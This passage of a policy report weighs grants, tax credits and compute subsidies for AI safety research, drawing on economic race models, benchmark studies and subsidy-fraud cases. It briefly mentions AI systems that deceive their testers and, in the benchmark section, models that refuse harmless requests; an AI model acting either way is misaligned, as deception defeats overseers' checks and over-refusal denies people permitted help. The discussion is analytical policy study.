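Grants and credits are substitutes if each weakens the other's effect, and complements if each strengthens it. Pless (2021), in *Are “Complementary Policies” Substitutes?*, uses a model to show that if a firm does not relabel other spending as research, the two can be complements only when the firm is short of finance. A firm with enough money has already funded every project it expects to be profitable, so a second subsidy mostly pays for work it was going to do anyway.

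Pless tested this with two British size limits. One allowed firms with fewer than 50 employees to receive a larger share of their project costs from Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. She measured the effect of the extra grant money at that limit before and after the government raised the tax credit rate by 39%. With the higher credit, grants had a much greater effect on small firms' research spending, enough to more than double it. The increase was concentrated in firms that seemed short of money, judging by their short-term debt, profits and funds available for investment.

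For larger firms, Pless used a limit of 500 employees, below which the tax credit was 17 percentage points higher on average. The higher credit halved the effect of a grant on these firms. She therefore recommends giving small firms both credits and grants, and larger firms only one of the two.

Small firms could appear to do more research by relabelling other spending, but Pless found evidence against this. The firms' ordinary investment did not change, they did not pass the subsidy on to shareholders, and their productivity rose. In the journal version, Pless also reports that combining credits and grants led more firms to start doing research. A subsidy for AI safety work could likewise bring in new organisations as well as expand existing ones.

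The study's weak point is its data. Pless (2025) explains in an appendix to *Are Complementary Policies Substitutes?* that only 1,614 of 5,301 small firms had the employment figures needed to tell which side of the limit they were on. She also counted missing research spending as zero, though her checks suggest that this did not distort the result. Because average spending was low, it may still be modest even after doubling.

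Better official data would be hard to find. Pless notes that Britain's survey of business research misses so many small firms that the tax authority's total for 2020–21 was 42% higher. Innovate UK's *Smart Grant impact evaluation report* (2026) compared winners with high-scoring applicants that did not receive a grant, which is the right kind of comparison. But it could match only 38% of the firms to the business research survey, which left 597 winners and 1,340 declined applicants.

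Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Petrin and Radicic (2023) followed Spanish manufacturers and found that grants and credits neither strengthened nor weakened each other, whatever the size of the firm. Their study looked at whether firms introduced new products and processes, while Pless measured spending, so both results could be right. Nana Cheraa's review, *R&D tax credits verses R&D grants* (2023), includes a study in which support worked better when a tax credit followed a grant, but not in the opposite order. That fits the financing explanation, since a grant can pay for the start of a project and a credit can reward a firm for continuing it.

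### Cash or tax credits for wind farms?

The best evidence on the form of payment comes from American wind power. Developers who qualified for the section 1603 cash grant described earlier could instead take the usual tax credit of about $23 per megawatt-hour over ten years of production.

Wind developers' choices between a grant and a tax credit suggest what the credit is worth to them in cash. A $100 million wind farm might produce 240,000 megawatt-hours a year. The grant would pay 30% of the cost, or $30 million. The credit would be worth $5.5 million a year, or about $37 million today if the developer discounts future money at 8%. A developer that owes plenty of tax should choose the credit. A developer that takes the grant instead values each dollar of credit at 81 cents or less.

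Johnston (2019), in *Nonrefundable Tax Credits versus Grants*, uses these choices to compare the two subsidies and argues that non-refundable credits may stimulate less investment than grants. Mormann, a legal scholar, cites evidence that only a fraction of the value of renewable energy credits may reach new projects. American AI start-ups should lose even more of a credit's value, because they have no equivalent of the tax equity deals that wind developers used.

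But the wind programme also showed a drawback of paying early. Aldy, Gerarden and Sweeney (2022), in *Investment versus Output Subsidies*, found that wind farms that took the investment subsidy produced 10% to 12% less power than they would have with the output subsidy. Owners who took the output credit earned another $23 per megawatt-hour, so they had more reason to repair broken turbines quickly. Even after allowing for the effect on which farms were built, Aldy and colleagues conclude that output subsidies are more cost-effective over a wide range of targets.

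The two subsidies differed in what they rewarded as well as in form, so comparing them does not measure the harm from paying in cash. A government could have paid the output subsidy in cash and kept the incentive to produce power.

Most of the compute programmes described earlier resemble the investment subsidy, because they pay for processor-hours regardless of what the developer learns. Safety cannot be metered the way a wind farm's electricity can. If it could, paying for output would be better, but a funder can pay only for rough substitutes, such as a completed experiment.

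### Do the results apply to safety research?

Most of this research measures outcomes that matter to ordinary businesses. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) reviews about 20 years of studies on private research spending and on results such as patents and productivity growth. By such measures, a start-up that relabelled a popular chatbot as safety work would look successful. But suppose a nonprofit laboratory used a grant to develop a test for deception in AI models and published it for free. The grant would appear to have achieved nothing, even if every large laboratory adopted the test, because the nonprofit would have no patents, revenue or venture capital.

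The samples also leave out many of the organisations that do safety research. Pless removed universities and charities from her data, and the American and European grant programmes were for businesses. How much a grant helps a nonprofit laboratory depends largely on whether donors give less after it wins the grant, which studies of companies cannot measure.

Support does more for organisations that are short of finance, and this finding is the most likely to apply to AI developers because it appears in American, British and European data and has a clear explanation. Pless treats low profits as a sign that a small firm lacks money, which is reasonable for most small firms but would be a bad test for a large AI laboratory that loses billions while investors compete to give it more. Her results for larger firms suggest that a second subsidy for such a laboratory would add little.

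None of these studies examines anything closely comparable to compute. The nearest evidence is Agrawal and colleagues' finding that Canadian firms increased spending on outside contractors more than on wages. Contracts can be shorter commitments than hiring employees, and so can processor rentals, so developers might respond quickly to a compute subsidy. But if a large programme pushed up rental prices, successful and unsuccessful applicants would both pay more, and comparing them would miss the cost to renters without the subsidy.

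Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of a compute subsidy that uses a comparison group. Programme operators publish counts of projects and services, which do not show what users would have done without the programmes.

Governments could find out by tracking the applicants they reject, though most safety programmes are too small for this to work well. Detecting an effect as large as Howell's, a rise from 10% to 19%, takes about 240 winners and 240 losers by the usual statistical standards, even if a lottery decides who wins. The final stage of Britain's Alignment Project had 60 winners and 41 losers, so an evaluator could reliably detect only a rise from 10% to about 30% or more.

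A compute programme could more easily reach the necessary size, because it can divide processor time into many small awards. The $100 million of credits that AMP pledged to the Genesis Mission would buy about 20 million processor hours, enough to give 400 research groups 50,000 hours each. If 800 groups passed a basic quality check, a lottery could choose the 400 that received the time. Two years later, experts who did not know which groups had won could rate the work of all 800. The evaluator could also count how often other laboratories had used that work.

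## Does subsidising smaller developers make AI safer?

Credits and grants can lead small firms to do more research, but more research does not always make AI safer. A subsidised developer may use its compute to build more powerful AI, and its rivals may cut safety work to keep up. Economists study these effects with mathematical models of a race between AI developers. The models give some support for subsidising safety work, but much less for making compute cheaper for every developer. They also describe companies competing to build the most advanced AI, which few small developers do.

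### Cheaper compute for every competitor

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe a race in which each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance of all developers. The winner collects a prize if nobody causes a disaster. A disaster harms every developer, whoever caused it.

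Two equations show what the compute produces:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. A measures how productive the developer is at safety, and B measures how productive it is at performance. If safety compute rises by 1%, the odds rise by about α%. If performance compute rises by 1%, performance rises by about β%. Theta (θ) measures how much harder it is to make stronger AI safe. If performance rises by 1%, the odds fall by about θ%.

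Suppose compute gets cheaper, and a developer multiplies both uses by c. The extra safety compute multiplies the odds by c^α. Performance rises by a factor of c^β, which divides the odds by c^(θβ). Together:

new odds = old odds × c^(α − θβ)

More compute therefore makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α ÷ β. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. The table shows what happens above and below it.

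| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the odds of doubling all compute | Multiplied by 1.19 | Multiplied by 0.71 |
| Chance that one developer avoids a disaster, starting from 90% | 91.5% | 86.4% |
| Chance that two such developers both avoid one, starting from 81% | 83.6% | 74.7% |
| Safety compute needed to keep the odds steady if performance compute doubles | 1.41 times as much | 4 times as much |

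The table assumes that developers divide their compute as before. Jensen and colleagues also let developers change the split, and used a computer to find the point at which none could gain by changing only its own spending. The same dividing line held for identical developers across the many values they tried, though they did not prove this mathematically.

They do not estimate θ, and it probably depends on the kind of failure. Few people would buy a self-driving car that often crashed, so its maker has to improve safety and performance together. In that case, θ may be low or even negative. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that fierce competition should make companies invest heavily in preventing many types of accident, but that frontier AI companies neglect research on catastrophes. An AI system that can deceive its testers is harder to check than one that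 cannot, which suggests a higher θ for catastrophic risks. If so, a general compute subsidy could make chatbots more reliable and a catastrophe more likely.

### Helping one developer

A government could instead lower the price of compute for one developer. In the simulations, if that price falls far enough, the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100%. The developer's rivals can barely compete, so it no longer needs to hurry and can spend its cheap compute on safety. This result assumes that the developer wants only to win. If it also gains from having stronger AI sooner, it may keep using its compute to improve performance after its rivals have fallen behind.

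A modest subsidy can make AI less safe, even if it goes to the more cautious developer, because a rival may cut its safety work to catch up. Suppose the cautious developer has a 95% chance of avoiding a disaster, its rival has a 90% chance, and either can cause one. The chance that both avoid it is 85.5%. With the subsidy, the cautious developer might reach 96% while the rival falls to 85%, which would lower the combined chance to 81.6%. These figures are invented, but there is some experimental evidence that developers might react this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified race developed AI less safely when they fell behind.

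Jensen and colleagues also tested a race in which one developer was twice as productive at improving performance, and the government could halve the price of compute for either or both. When θ was very high, it was safest to subsidise neither developer. When θ was moderately high, it was safest to subsidise only the more productive one, because a wider lead let it spend more on safety. Subsidising the weaker one narrowed the gap and encouraged both to spend less on safety. If safety gets only a little harder as AI improves, a close race does less harm, and helping the weaker developer can be better.

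Whether to subsidise the more cautious developer depends on why it is more cautious. If one developer thinks safety is difficult and the other thinks it is almost trivial, subsidising the first is better, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. If their beliefs are closer, the subsidy may do more good at the less cautious company. The same is often true if the developers differ in how much they would lose from a disaster. The one with less to lose is quicker to sacrifice safety when it falls behind, so giving it a lead can reduce the danger more than giving its rival one.

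A government would find it hard to base policy on these results, because it would have to know each company's private beliefs and how strongly its rivals would react. It would also find it hard to defend rewarding the company that cares less about disaster. The results are more useful as a warning that a small subsidy to a somewhat safer competitor may not help.

### More companies in the race

A subsidy may also allow a new company to join the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies this race, in which each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

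Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms there are. Below a critical number, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI, even allowing for the chance of catastrophe, and extra resources can then make AGI safer. Harris School of Public Policy (2026) quotes Dziuda as saying that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support them, so that they have room to work on both safety and capability.

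When there are more firms than the critical number, they expect to lose from reaching AGI but race anyway. A firm that left the race would still suffer if another caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. In that case, more resources per firm make AGI more dangerous. The critical number follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody can observe it in the real industry, so a government cannot tell by counting today's laboratories whether subsidising them all would help.

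Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar result about entry using a different argument. He takes his study of how one laboratory should divide its compute and extends it to several laboratories that compete. A catastrophe would destroy what all of them stand to gain, but each counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go. If there are three equal laboratories, each ignores two-thirds of the group's loss, and if there are six, each ignores five-sixths and so has more reason to hurry. In the cases Gan calculates, total risk rises as laboratories join, even when each one devotes a smaller share of its compute to making AI more powerful.

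In both studies, a newcomer is another company that wants to win. A newcomer with different aims could have the opposite effect. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve the outcome in some circumstances, partly because private firms respond by slowing down. But the effect may be limited, because in Gan's calculations, when one laboratory slows to the pace that would be best for the group, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. A subsidised laboratory that promises to be careful would therefore achieve much less than a rule that bound every laboratory.

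### Rewards for safe conduct, penalties for unsafe conduct

Governments can also base support on how a developer behaves. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, compare rewards with punishments in a model of a race where developers imitate whichever strategy is most successful. Safe developers bear an extra cost and move more slowly than unsafe ones, who may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains.

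Suppose unsafe developers move at speed 1.5 and have a 50% chance of disaster. If everyone is unsafe, the group gains 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as much as if everyone is safe, so the group does better when everyone is safe. But an unsafe developer competing against a safe one gets to the whole prize first, and its expected gain is 0.75 of a prize. If it were safe too, the two would share the prize and it would get half. Developers therefore tend to become unsafe.

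At this speed, the conflict exists when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without any incentive. Below 33%, the group gains more from the extra speed than it loses through disasters, so pushing developers to be safe reduces useful innovation.

The incentives in this model come from other developers, not from a government. A safe developer can slow an unsafe one, perhaps by refusing to share knowledge with it, or can help another safe one move faster. Either action also slows the developer that takes it. Punishment usually reduces unsafe behaviour at least as well as reward, and it can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. Rewards work only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 0.5 and the recipient gains 1.5, developers that reward one another can hold out against unsafe rivals when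 the chance of disaster is above 56%, instead of 78%.

Strong punishment can also suppress risk-taking that would have benefited the group, while rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when the risk is clearly high. This is a reasonable argument for subsidising safe conduct early on, but weaker for catastrophic AI risk. In their model, a disaster wipes out only the unsafe developer's own gains. If it also killed or injured other people, risk-taking would benefit society less often, and strict penalties would do less harm.

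Public money solves one problem with rewards. When developers fund the rewards themselves, those that behave safely but never reward anyone do better than those that pay, so the payers tend to disappear. A government does not compete in the race, so it can keep paying. Its rewards could still fail if they were too small. For example, a developer that expects to gain $1 billion by skipping safety work to get ahead will not slow down for a $1 million grant.

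### Are small developers in the race?

The start-up from the earlier examples spends $800,000 a year on compute. Put it into Jensen and colleagues' race against two laboratories that each spend $5 billion, and assume that all three are equally productive and devote the same share to performance. Each laboratory has 6,250 times as much compute, so with β at 0.5 it has about 79 times the start-up's performance:

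1 ÷ (79 + 79 + 1) ≈ 0.6%

The formula gives a company that cannot afford to train a frontier model a 0.6% chance of beating the leading laboratories, which is far too high. It suits competitors of roughly similar size and leaves out the minimum spending needed to take part. The 2023 model also does not let developers enter or leave, so it cannot show whether a subsidy would turn a small company into a serious competitor, the effect Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would worry about.

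Most small developers will never compete with the leading laboratories. A start-up that sells software for checking invoices may use subsidised compute to improve its product without changing how quickly OpenAI or Anthropic works. But a new laboratory that has raised $2 billion and sold nothing may already be a competitor, and under a revenue test it could claim general compute support as a small developer. A start-up can also affect the race indirectly if a leading laboratory buys it or copies a method it developed with public money.

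None of these models includes a research group that works on safety but builds no frontier system. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their results for cautious developers would not apply to someone who cared only about safety. Their equations still suggest that such a group could help by publishing a method that makes developers' safety work more productive, which would raise A. In the example with θ at 2, doubling everyone's compute multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 0.71. A method that made safety compute 41% more productive for everyone would cancel that fall, if developers did not respond by cutting their own safety work.

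*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to including outside researchers. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither controls. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, a leading firm has reason to pause until safety catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

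Faster safety progress makes pausing more likely because it shortens the wait, which is a good argument for funding outside safety research. But firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as they can, since each may expect the other to press ahead. The benefit of safety spending seems similarly limited in Gan's figures. Making every laboratory spend a quarter of its compute on safety, up from 5%, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while coordinating on a slower pace reduces it to 4.1%. The 75% comes from an imagined scenario, so the comparison matters more than the exact percentages.

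His assumptions also allow a rough estimate for smaller sums. A laboratory that spends $5 billion on compute and gives 5% of it to safety spends $250 million on safety compute. Suppose the government paid outside groups for another $25 million of safety compute, and every laboratory could use the published results as readily as its own. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and that the rest grows with the square root of safety compute:

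0.5 + 0.5 × √1.1 ≈ 1.024

Learning would speed up by 2.4%. If the laboratories did not go faster in response, this would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 74%. Even one percentage point would be worth far more than $25 million if the scenario were realistic. But outside groups could do much more if they found something the laboratories would have missed.

### The case for wider access

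Outside testers have no product to protect, so they can publish results that a laboratory would rather hide. This may also affect the race. Fudenberg and Koh show that if a firm can keep its progress secret for a time, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes an understanding to slow down harder to sustain. Testers could help reveal how capable unreleased systems are, but they would need access to those systems as well as compute.

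Small groups may also try more varied methods. Suppose each of ten independent approaches to detecting deception has a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If all ten groups try the same approach, the chance stays at about 10%. A programme that gives all its compute to researchers trained at the same few laboratories could lose much of this benefit, even if each project looked excellent on its own.

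Some people also want wider access because they fear a few companies will gain too much power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a warning that a company with a decisive lead in AI could turn economic dominance into political control. Jensen and colleagues count the danger of an accident but not the danger that the winner might misuse its position, which is a serious gap in the argument for one heavily subsidised leader. A policy that looks safest in their model could leave the public dependent on one company's good intentions.

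However, giving 500 start-ups a small amount of compute would do little to check the power of a laboratory that spends billions. To challenge the leaders, a government would have to help create large new competitors, and judging by the other models, this could make the race more dangerous. Scrutiny and variety are better reasons to subsidise small developers than the hope of breaking up the industry's concentration, because they do not require new competitors. A nonprofit, for example, can find a flaw in a leading company's AI without building a rival to it.

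Wider access can also make a disaster more likely. If each developer has an independent 95% chance of avoiding one, the chance that all of them do is 86% with three developers and 60% with ten. This applies only to developers whose systems could cause a disaster. A group testing a small model for bias does not add to this risk, but one making a powerful model better at cyber-attacks might, even if it trained nothing from scratch.

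Publishing research can also reduce racing or increase it. In Gan's model, if all laboratories immediately publish their discoveries about making AI more powerful, none can get ahead, and they slow to the pace that is best for the group. A condition that makes only subsidised small developers publish would not have this effect, because the large laboratories could use the small developers' discoveries and keep their own secret. Such a condition makes more sense for safety methods, because everyone gains when a rival copies them.

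### Three kinds of compute support

A government can give compute for any purpose, reserve it for safety work, or allow any purpose if the recipient meets safety conditions. The first equations show how different the results can be for a laboratory in the race. Suppose the laboratory uses 100 units of compute for safety and 900 for performance, and has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. α and β are both 0.5, θ is 2, and the government gives the laboratory another 100 units of compute.

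| Support | Compute for safety | Compute for performance | Chance of avoiding a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 90.0% |
| Any use, divided as before | 110 | 990 | 89.6% |
| Reserved for safety, and added to the laboratory's own safety work | 200 | 900 | 92.7% |
| Reserved for safety, but the laboratory moves its own safety compute to performance | 100 | 1,000 | 89.0% |
| Any use, if at least 15% of all its compute goes to safety | 165 | 935 | 91.8% |

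*The table leaves out how rivals would respond.*

Subsidising compute without restricting its use is hardest to justify on safety grounds when the recipient is a laboratory in the AI race, because such laboratories may already be spending too much. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that companies invest more than is good for society when most of the rewards go to the winner. A subsidy would add to that spending. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes charging laboratories instead. An intermediary would help them share compute and data, for a fee large enough to cover the extra risk of catastrophe from faster progress.

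Reserved compute can be the best choice in the table or the worst, depending on what the laboratory does with its own compute. If it already does 100 units of safety work, it can move that work to the government's machines and use its own for performance. AI would then become more dangerous even though every hour of subsidised compute went to safety. The contract therefore needs to set a minimum for the laboratory's own safety work, and the programme would have to verify it. Reserving compute is much simpler for a nonprofit that does only safety research, because it has no performance work to move compute to.

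Safety conditions on a subsidy can influence all of a laboratory's compute, including compute the government did not pay for. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the 2023 paper, Jensen writes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising, and that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit is "probably much better". The paper leaves such contracts for future research, so this is Jensen's judgement rather than one of the paper's results.

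A subsidy also has to be worth accepting with its conditions attached. If the government in the example demanded that more than about 18% of the laboratory's compute go to safety, the laboratory would have less left for performance than it had without the subsidy, and might refuse. For a laboratory with a $5 billion compute bill, $5 million of public compute could raise the safety share only from 10% to about 10.1% without reducing the compute left for performance. Small subsidies therefore cannot buy much caution from large laboratories, but laws can require it without paying them.

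Safety conditions on subsidised compute could work better for developers that need the compute. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes later work by Han and others in which only developers that have volunteered to follow safety rules face penalties for breaking them. This reduced unsafe conduct without discouraging useful risk-taking where the danger was low. A compute contract could work similarly if developers accepted the rules along with the compute and had to repay the support for breaking them. But the rules wouldn't bind developers that never applied, and those developers might be the most reckless.

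For ordinary small developers, limiting the amount of subsidised compute may be enough. Training a model at the threshold in the state AI laws takes about 35 million hours on a B200 processor. A Fast Lane allocation in Barcelona provides the equivalent of about 25,000 hours, so a developer would need 1,400 of them. A government can let a start-up use one allocation for any lawful product with little effect on the race. If the start-up later asks for hundreds of times as much, or wants to adapt a powerful model for dangerous work, the government should reserve the compute for safety work or attach conditions, whatever the company's revenue.

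## How can a programme verify safety work and prevent abuse?

Reserving money or compute for safety work helps only if someone can distinguish that work from other AI research. This is hard even when applicants are honest, because one project can make a model both safer and more capable. Programmes that pay cash also attract dishonest applicants.

### One project, two effects

Suppose the start-up from the earlier examples trains a model to write out its reasoning and check each step. Supervisors can then spot a deceptive step, and the model also gets better at mathematics, which customers will pay for. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have come to call this kind of training "scalable oversight", a safety term for supervising AI that outperforms its supervisors.

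To measure the overlap, Ren and colleagues combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability into a capability score for each model. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on common safety benchmarks, which test properties such as honesty. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

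Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. The correlation was 82% for a test of everyday moral knowledge and 81% for TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. For comparison, tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, was negatively correlated with capability, at between −28% and −43%. More capable models were also more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them.

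A laboratory could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model and present the result as safety progress. Truthfulness still matters, but if it improves whenever models get larger, a subsidy for it mostly pays for improvements that would have happened anyway.

Later studies used newer models and found less clear results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that claimed to measure the same property often ranked the models differently, and those for ethics and bias correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other. Desai and colleagues caution that these results do not prove the tests are bad, because each property may have many aspects.

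The ability to refuse harmful requests was clearly distinct from general capability, but models that refused them more reliably also tended to refuse harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found the same trade-off among 134 models and concluded that eight safety benchmarks measured three separate abilities. A programme that paid for refusals alone would also reward models for refusing harmless requests.

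A crude strategy can even beat a real attempt. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its score combines the share of the model's warnings that are correct with the share of unsafe records it catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores:

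2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.690

That beat five of the 21 models tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Benchmark scores are useful evidence for an expert reviewer, but a government should not use them to calculate payments.

### Three tests for what counts

A programme can define safety work by a list of activities, by the project's purpose or by its published results. The choice matters, as the reasoning project shows.

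A list of qualifying work is easiest for a small applicant to understand. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes one with eight areas. Narotzki reports that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, such as alignment research and testing against attacks, and refine them as the field matures. They argue that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research. But the reasoning project would pass as alignment research even if the start-up only wanted a model better at mathematics.

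Under a purpose test, the start-up would have to explain which risk the project addresses and how it will check whether the risk falls. The project would qualify if the plan included an experiment on whether supervisors catch more deception. The test would exclude some work that a list would admit, but a skilled writer can give almost any project a safety purpose. Ren and colleagues name grant applications as one source of mislabelled safety research. Another is the habit of treating anything by a well-known safety team as safety work.

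Results are harder to fake. The start-up could apply its method to a fixed model and measure the effects on safety and capability. If supervisors catch 60% of deceptive steps instead of 40%, and the mathematics score stays at 70%, the method has probably improved safety. If the mathematics score rises to 85% and supervisors still catch 40%, the project advanced capability, whatever the start-up promised in its application. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers often abandon such controls once a benchmark becomes popular, so the funding agreement would have to require them.

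Under a results test, small developers have to spend the money before they have evidence to show, and an honest experiment may fail. The programme should therefore check that the recipient ran the promised experiment and reported it fully, without requiring the score to rise. A list is probably enough for a $50,000 credit, while a $1 million award justifies a review of the work's purpose and then its results.

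Tax officials may lack the expertise for either review. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Arbel (2025) suggests that the IRS use its experience with research claims, require detailed safety documentation and draw on industry benchmarks. Given what the studies found, the documentation is likely to be more useful than the benchmarks.

Officials could also rely on outside experts. For carbon-capture credits, the IRS has told companies that an engineer or geologist must certify their annual reports for 2025. A safety researcher would have to certify a judgement rather than a quantity that can be checked, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the certificate cost $5,000, it would also use up a tenth of a $50,000 credit.

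### Would companies disguise capability work?

Arbel accepts that safety work is hard to distinguish from capability work, but doubts that companies would exploit this. He argues that they already have strong incentives to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be "economically irrational", especially given the risk to their reputation.

This argument is persuasive for a rich laboratory deciding whether to divert a small grant. It is less persuasive when a laboratory can simply relabel planned engineering as safety work. With an uncapped 25% credit, relabelling $200 million of work would bring in $50 million. The main deterrent is that many employees would know about the relabelling, and one of them might disclose it.

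The argument fails for a start-up short of cash, which wants to do more capability work than it can afford. Under the capped credit described earlier, which pays half of the first $500,000 of safety spending, it could relabel $400,000 of product development as safety work and collect $200,000. That would cover its salaries for two months, perhaps long enough to find an investor. If the company would otherwise close, it has little reputation to protect, and only a handful of people would need to keep the relabelling secret.

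### Three programmes that paid too easily

Unlike a credit against tax owed, a cash payment can go to a company with no actual business. Canada, Britain and the United States have all found this to be a serious problem.

From 1983 to 1985, Canada's scientific research tax credit allowed a company to sell a credit to an investor before doing the research. In a typical deal, simplified here, the company promised C$1 million of research and sold an investor a C$1 million note that came with a C$500,000 credit. It then bought the note back almost immediately for C$550,000. The investor made C$50,000. The company kept C$450,000 and owed a special tax of C$500,000, which it could cancel by doing the research.

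Start-ups could get cash in advance this way without profits or a bank loan, but a dishonest one could pass the cash to its owners and leave the government with a claim on a company with no assets. The investor kept the credit either way, so it had little reason to check the research. The investor also didn't have to owe enough tax to use the whole credit, because the Government of Canada (1983) let it treat the unused part as a capital loss.

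Officials had expected that year's changes to research taxes to cost about C$100 million a year. Unofficial estimates later put the cost of this credit alone at C$1.9 billion. A 1986 Globe and Mail investigation, listed in the archive of the journalists' association IRE, put the lost revenue at $3 billion over three years. Both figures include money that paid for real research as well as money lost to fraud. The replacement credit paid a company only after it had spent the money. A speaker defending the new system stressed this change in a 1994 parliamentary debate (openparliament.ca).

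Britain's R&D tax relief for small firms was paid after the research, but this did not prevent abuse. TaxWatch's *Are small businesses tax dodgers or tax victims?* describes firms that prepared claims for a commission. Some of these firms submitted thousands of implausible claims. One example, in notltd's *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud*, was a pub that claimed for developing a vegan menu.

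The table gives estimates by HMRC, the British tax authority. The overall figures for the first two years come from Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025). Those for small firms come from TaxWatch's *The SME R&D tax relief scheme* for 2021–22 and ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report and Accounts 2024/2025* for 2022–23. The last row comes from BDO's *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims*.

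| Year | Error and fraud, all research reliefs | Error and fraud, small-firm scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 17.6% (£1.34 billion) | 25% (£1.2 billion) |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% (£759 million) | 14.7% (£652 million) |
| 2024–25 | 5.9% (£481 million) | 10.6% (£339 million) |

These figures include honest mistakes as well as fraud. Part of the fall may come from a change in how HMRC calculates the losses, and the 2024–25 figures are projections. Small firms look worse partly because HMRC checked a random sample of their claims but, as TaxWatch points out, not of large companies' claims.

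The government responded with several changes:

- In April 2023 it cut the cash rate for most loss-making small firms from about 33% of qualifying spending to 18.6%, which made false claims less rewarding.
- Since August 2023, every claim has needed a form that describes the research and names any adviser.
- HMRC now normally pays the company directly, so advisers can no longer collect the refund and take their fee from it.
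- From April 2024 the government merged most of the small-firm scheme with the one for large companies, as Azets' *HMRC's R&D tax relief update signals need for stronger compliance & governance* explains.

Error and fraud in the research reliefs have fallen, but the NAO, which audits public spending, qualified its opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts because of them.

**The US employee retention credit.** Congress created this credit in March 2020 for employers that kept paying staff when the pandemic closed their business or sharply cut their sales. It was worth up to $5,000 per employee for 2020 and, for most employers, up to $21,000 for 2021. A firm with ten employees could claim up to $260,000 over the two years. Employers claimed the credit on their payroll tax returns, as with the research offset, but the IRS also paid out any amount above the tax owed.

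Employers could claim for years afterwards by amending old returns, and promoters who took a share of the refunds advertised heavily. In September 2023 the IRS stopped processing new claims. In June 2024 it announced that it had reviewed more than a million claims, worth about $86 billion. Between 10% and 20% showed clear signs of being wrong, and another 60% to 70% carried an unacceptable level of risk. The review was a screening exercise, so many of the risky claims may have been valid, but honest employers still had to wait while the IRS checked them.

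Promoters who took a percentage of the refund made the problem worse in both countries. An adviser that takes 20% of a $200,000 refund earns $40,000 whether or not the claim is true, and may have closed by the time officials check the claim. An AI programme could ban percentage fees. It could also fine advisers who file false claims, since established advisers usually have more to lose than any one client.

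### The limit of clawback

Governments usually rely on clawback, which means recovering the money and adding a fine. This cannot deter a recipient that will have nothing left to take. If only money matters to the recipient, cheating pays when:

S > p × the smaller of (S + fine) and the recipient's assets

S is the subsidy, and p is the chance that the government detects and pursues the cheating. The assets are whatever the government can still seize at that point.

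Suppose the subsidy and the fine are $200,000 each, p is 0.3 and the start-up has $50,000 left. It nominally owes $400,000, but the government can collect only $50,000, so the expected penalty is:

0.3 × $50,000 = $15,000

The start-up risks $15,000 on average to gain $200,000. Raising the fine to $2 million would not change that risk, because the start-up could not pay the higher fine either.

| Recipient | Subsidy | Fine | Chance of detection | Assets | Expected penalty | Does cheating pay? |
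|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $200,000 | $200,000 | 30% | $50,000 | $15,000 | Yes |
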